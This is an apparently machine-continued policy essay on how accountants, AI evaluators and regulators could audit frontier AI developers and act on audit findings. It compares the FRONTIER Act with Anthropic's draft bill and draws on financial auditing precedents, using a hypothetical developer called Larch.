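Accounting firms are much bigger than the specialist evaluators. KPMG's member firms have more than 276,000 people in 138 countries and territories, while METR has fewer than 50. Few of KPMG's people could design a test for a dangerous model, but an audit also involves a lot of work that does not require this skill, such as tracing thousands of log entries, comparing approvals with computing bills and interviewing staff in several offices.

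James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that accounting firms will have no trouble hiring technical experts. They think fitting those experts' work into an audit that meets professional standards will be harder. This seems right for a small number of audits, though the firms would compete with AI developers for the same few people.

Accountants also work under rules that AI evaluators mostly lack. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, emphasises that accountants need a licence and must follow strict rules on independence. The journal's publisher, the AICPA, has an interest in winning this work for its members, but the point is sound. California already gives licensed accountants some credit for these rules.

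Their rules on evidence may be even more useful. Suppose Larch expects a bad result halfway through an audit and asks the firm to exclude internal models. Under ISAE 3000, the firm may not agree without a reasonable justification, and even if it agrees, it may not disregard the evidence it has already found. It must also keep a running list of uncorrected errors, except clearly trivial ones. By contrast, companies in METR's pilot of early 2026 could withdraw quietly before they approved the release of their information.

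Accounting firms can also be sued, and they have enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. This gives them a reason to be careful, but they sometimes respond by saying very little. Fear of liability was one of Morgan's reasons for holding back on AI models, and it may help explain why DSA auditors avoided conclusions on duties under investigation. A firm that audited Larch might protect itself by limiting its opinion to dates and signatures.

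Some accountants warn that a push to sell "fast and easy" SOC reports in large numbers could damage the reports' quality and objectivity, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The same could happen to AI safety audits if developers chose whichever auditor would certify them fastest.

### Joint teams of accountants and AI evaluators

Accountants and AI evaluators could work on the same team. Richard Jackson of EY, quoted in *A new frontier*, recommends that auditors and technology specialists assess the risks together. The benefit would depend on who controls the team's report.

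Suppose 100 developers each release a dangerous model. Thirty skipped a test or an approval, and the other 70 followed every procedure but used a weak test or safeguard. Accountants working alone might catch 90% of the skipped steps and 10% of the weak tests or safeguards, or 34 developers. Evaluators working alone might catch 30% of the skipped steps and 60% of the weak tests or safeguards, or 51 developers. If the two groups' chances of success were independent and the report included everything either group found, a joint team would catch about 73.

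Suppose the accountants control the report and leave out half of the problems that only the evaluators found, because they cannot judge those problems or fear a lawsuit. The joint team would then report problems at about 53 developers, hardly more than the evaluators would report alone. These rates are invented, but a joint team could disappoint in this way even if everyone on it were competent.

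An accounting firm could sign the whole report and use the evaluators as specialists, so readers would know who is responsible. But the partner who signs must understand the evaluators' work well enough to vouch for it, and may drop findings that seem too uncertain. Under AIUC-1, accountants instead supply evidence to AIUC, the technical organisation, which understands the tests and decides whether to issue a certificate. This keeps accountants from overruling the evaluators, but leaves the final decision to a body that may not be bound by the rules for licensed accountants.

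A better arrangement for frontier developers, at least for now, would be a single report with two signed conclusions. The accountants would give an opinion on whether the developer ran its tests, obtained approvals and recorded exceptions. The evaluators would judge whether the tests could reveal the danger and whether the safeguards worked, and would decline to give a conclusion where the science was too weak. The developer would have to publish both conclusions together, so that it could not publicise only the favourable one. In Larch's case, the public would learn that the company had followed its procedures and that its biology test was out of date.

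Each group would still need to read the other's evidence. The accountants might discover that Larch had given the evaluators a different model from the one customers used. The evaluators might notice that a form the accountants had accepted described a test that could not have worked.

Accountants could check an evaluator's competence without repeating its work. For example, a firm could plant a known flaw in each of ten test models and ask the evaluator to find them all. An evaluator with an even chance of finding each flaw would find all ten about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). A poor score would be a good reason to hire a different evaluator, but a perfect score would not prove that the evaluator could find every danger in Larch's model, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

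Evaluators could also learn to do the accountants' part. ISAE 3000 allows competent non-accountants to use it, provided they follow ethics and quality control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. An organisation such as METR would have to train staff in auditing, set up an internal review of its reports and meet strict independence requirements. That would be a lot of work for a small nonprofit, but there are only a few frontier developers to audit, so the organisation would not need to be nearly as large as KPMG.

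## Making a finding lead to a consequence

Suppose Larch's auditors sign a report saying that Larch released a model before its biology results came in. For that finding to lead to a consequence, it has to reach an authority, and Larch needs a deadline for fixing the problem. The authority needs the legal power to act on the breach and staff who can understand the report. Somebody also has to check the auditors, because an authority cannot safely act on careless work.

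### Duties to report and repair

Larch itself will tell Illinois officials about its breach. US securities law has had a stronger rule for financial auditors since 1995. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act at a public company must tell its managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company does not correct it, the auditor must report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC, the US securities regulator. If it does not, the auditor must send the SEC the report.

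The US Government Accountability Office counted only about 30 of these reports from 1996 to May 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The rule may have done some good that this count doesn't show, because an auditor can use the threat of a report to make managers give way. But the auditor must first decide that an act was probably illegal, that it was material and that the company's response was too weak. An auditor who wants to keep the client can avoid reporting by deciding that any one of these conditions isn't met. A duty for AI auditors would be harder to avoid if plain facts triggered it, such as a release date earlier than the test date.

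The PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, gives a firm 12 months to fix problems that inspectors find in its quality controls. The board keeps its criticism secret during that time, then publishes it if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction. In 2011 Deloitte became the first Big Four firm to miss the deadline, and the board published criticisms from a 2008 report. By contrast, a platform that receives a bad audit under the EU's Digital Services Act only has to reply within a month. A year would be too long for an AI model that changes every week, but a developer could face the same rule with a limit of 30 or 60 days.

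### The extra inspections in Gujarat

An authority that receives more findings may not punish more companies. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Gujarat, separate from the one on auditors' pay, in which the state regulator's own staff did the inspections. The study covered 960 heavily polluting plants, and the researchers picked 481 of them at random for extra visits, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

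The 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that plants selected for the experiment were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose slightly, and average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

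Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting explains the weak effect. The regulator saves its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found few of them. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may make ten visits a year to those it expects to be dirtiest. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results.

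An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 plants, 50 are extreme polluters and 450 are milder offenders. Inspectors who know where to look visit 100 plants and catch 30 of the extreme polluters. A new rule then sends them to another 100 plants chosen at random, where they find about 45 milder offenders and five extreme ones, though they already knew about some of the extreme ones. Citations rise by about 50 and penalties by five at most.

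A yearly audit of Larch could have the same effect if it listed 40 late signatures alongside one early release. The regulator might spend its time on the wrong findings, so the auditor should rank them by the harm they could cause. There are few enough frontier developers for an authority to examine them all, so it would mainly need to choose which models and decisions to target.

Despite these results, regulators may still need better information. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The experiment on auditors' pay reduced pollution, probably because more honest reports made the worst polluters fear penalties.

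### Reviews in which the regulator asks the questions

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a report on a bank or other regulated company from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The FCA decides what the report will cover, and can either approve a reviewer the company proposes or, since 2013, appoint one itself. The company pays in either case, but the report is for the FCA.

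An AI authority with this power could ask whether Larch's biology questions can reveal a dangerous model, and choose the biologist who answers. Larch could no longer limit the audit to promises it knew it had kept. The reviewer might still want Larch's business later, but it would also want the regulator to appoint it again.

One of the best-known of these reviews led to no penalty. In 2014 the FCA had Promontory, a consulting firm, examine how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had treated small businesses in financial trouble. Promontory reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment was widespread. In 2018 the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank because its powers did not cover most of the unit's work, and that a case against senior managers would probably fail. By then RBS had refunded some fees and opened a complaints process. The public could read the full report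 only after a parliamentary committee published it. Before an authority orders an AI audit, it should check that it could punish each breach the auditor might find.

An authority with the power to act can still waste a good report if its staff have the wrong skills. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment firm since 1992. The analyst Harry Markopolos had explained in detail why Madoff's returns were not believable. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but its inexperienced staff never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent source. An official would make a similar mistake by reading that Larch's model scored 58 against a threshold of 60 and not asking who wrote the questions.

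### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the biggest ones full time. These examiners have a legal right to the bank's records and can demand corrections in writing. The agency can follow up with a binding order or a fine. METR depends on a contract for its access and can only publish its criticism.

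Even with those powers, examiners often fail to follow through. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review led by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. In 2013, a US Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan Chase had exceeded its own risk limits more than 330 times before its heavy trading losses in 2012, and that the bank's examiners had not investigated the breaches they were told about.

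Examiners who work in one bank for years may come to see things as its managers do, or hope for a job there. US law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency. Embedded assessors need a similar rule, since AI developers can pay far more than a nonprofit evaluator can.

### Whether inspecting auditors improves their work

Most of the evidence from two decades of research suggests that the PCAOB's inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could not inspect some of these auditors because governments had kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed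 fewer signs of manipulating earnings. But countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) tested whether auditors became more accurate or only more severe. After inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's audits of financial controls, the firm became more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the new oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

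None of these researchers could observe the quality of an audit directly, and auditors may simply learn what inspectors look for. The PCAOB also judges firms against detailed standards that AI auditors do not yet have. An inspector of AI auditors could still start by checking whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for the conclusion it signed, because that check requires no new science.

### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

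The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private verifiers, sets out the most complete process for stopping a model after an audit finding. Verifiers would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and officials could demand the unredacted report. This would close the gap in Illinois, where the developer sees the report first and decides what to redact.

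After a critical report, Larch would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough, and Larch would have to send that opinion to Commerce within 30 days of receiving the report. If a later change to the model invalidated a favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within a week.

The bill sets deadlines for the plan but leaves officials to write rules on when a developer must carry out the corrections. Larch could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to submit a plan, and up to the same amount for failing to follow its own safety framework. If Larch released a model two weeks early and a court counted each day, the fine could reach $14 million, which Larch earns in about six hours.

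The bill is much stricter in the worst cases. Suppose the verifier decides on 1 March that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 March. The Secretary can suspend the model, including Larch's internal use of it, for up to 45 days, and can act before hearing from Larch if there is no time to wait. Larch can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must then justify the order and decide within 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if there is a fresh finding.

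Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, less than a fifth of Larch's daily revenue. The threat of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation would probably matter more.

The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious accounting firms to give clearer opinions, but it would leave the government's power over licences as almost the only check on a careless verifier.

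### Anthropic's draft and the argument over judges

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

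| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examiner | A verifier with a government licence | An evaluator who registers with Commerce |
| Imminent risk | Referral to the Secretary within 72 hours | Report to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Who stops the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Courts | Can review a final order, but not usually the first 45 days | Must approve before anything stops |
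| State laws on frontier audits | Overridden | Overridden in the leaked version |
| Position in early December 2026 | In committee | Not introduced |

Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill objected most to its provisions on evaluators and the judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports the complaint that evaluators could certify themselves. In thezvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says that officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. In the same post, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also finds the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but credits it with giving auditors better access and having them employed continuously.

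Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the judge's role as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should stop the model first and argue later. He adds that the thresholds are too high, because the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody and cost less than $1 billion, would not meet them. That objection is only partly right, because both texts concern the risk of future harm. An incident that did little damage could still justify an order if it showed that the next one might be catastrophic.

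Events in 2026 support both sides. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that in June, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the government learned that users could get around the model's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. A technical finding had stopped a leading model within days, without a new law or a judge. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government issued the order as an export control and did not publish it. Outsiders could not judge whether the flaw justified the response. DW reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious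 activity.

The FRONTIER Act would make such an episode easier to check by requiring the Secretary to tell Larch what would end the order, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order, with redactions. This seems a better compromise than requiring a judge's approval first, because a mistaken order would expire quickly, while waiting for a judge might allow irreversible harm. However, a developer could lose up to 45 days of business before a court looked at the evidence.

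### Where the bills stand

No federal bill that requires audits of frontier developers is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan, and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

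Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state law. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as early and private.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bipartisan AI bill. Reuters reported in September that the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz has since said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as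 Democrats hope to move quickly*).

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final bill would contain, and President Trump could veto it.

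A federal law could also remove an existing route to enforcement. The U.S. House of Representatives summary of the FRONTIER Act lists the Illinois law among those the Act aims to override. The Act requires its own yearly audit in wording similar to the Illinois law's, so developers would still face an audit if Congress passed the bill as written. If negotiators dropped the federal audit but kept the override, developers would not have to be audited.

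### Insurers, buyers, courts and investors

Private parties can also act on a bad audit. An insurer, for example, could raise Larch's premium or refuse cover. But insurers mainly care about losses their customers are legally bound to pay. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) calls insurance a complement to clear liability rather than a replacement for it.

Insurance for lawsuits against company directors has a discouraging record. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy it, and reported in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers did very little to monitor their customers' behavior. Premiums can also give a developer little reason to fix a problem. If an audit shows that a faulty filter raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion insured loss from 0.1% to 0.2%, the fair premium rises by only $1 million.

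Large buyers have more power. Many software companies already obtain security audits because business customers ask for them before signing a contract, though a customer who only wants to see a certificate may not read the findings. The US government used its buying power against Anthropic in February and March 2026, when it told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. No audit finding prompted this. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the government's justification and called the record "slim". A government could instead buy only from developers that had fixed the serious problems found in their audits. States could do this even under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves them free to set rules for their own purchases.

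Courts can use an audit's warnings as evidence when ordering compensation, and can sometimes stop a company from acting. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi, but this doesn't show that judges will grant such orders. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft from October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so they are most useful when the prospect of being sued deters developers.

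The evidence on investors is the most encouraging, though it comes from accounting. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) found that when auditors confirmed a change in the quality of a company's financial controls, its cost of raising money from shareholders changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Maria Ogneva and colleagues (2007) found no clear effect after adjusting for other differences between companies, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Investors have a direct interest in accurate accounts, but they have less reason to punish an AI developer for a weak biology test, and they might profit if it releases a model two weeks early.
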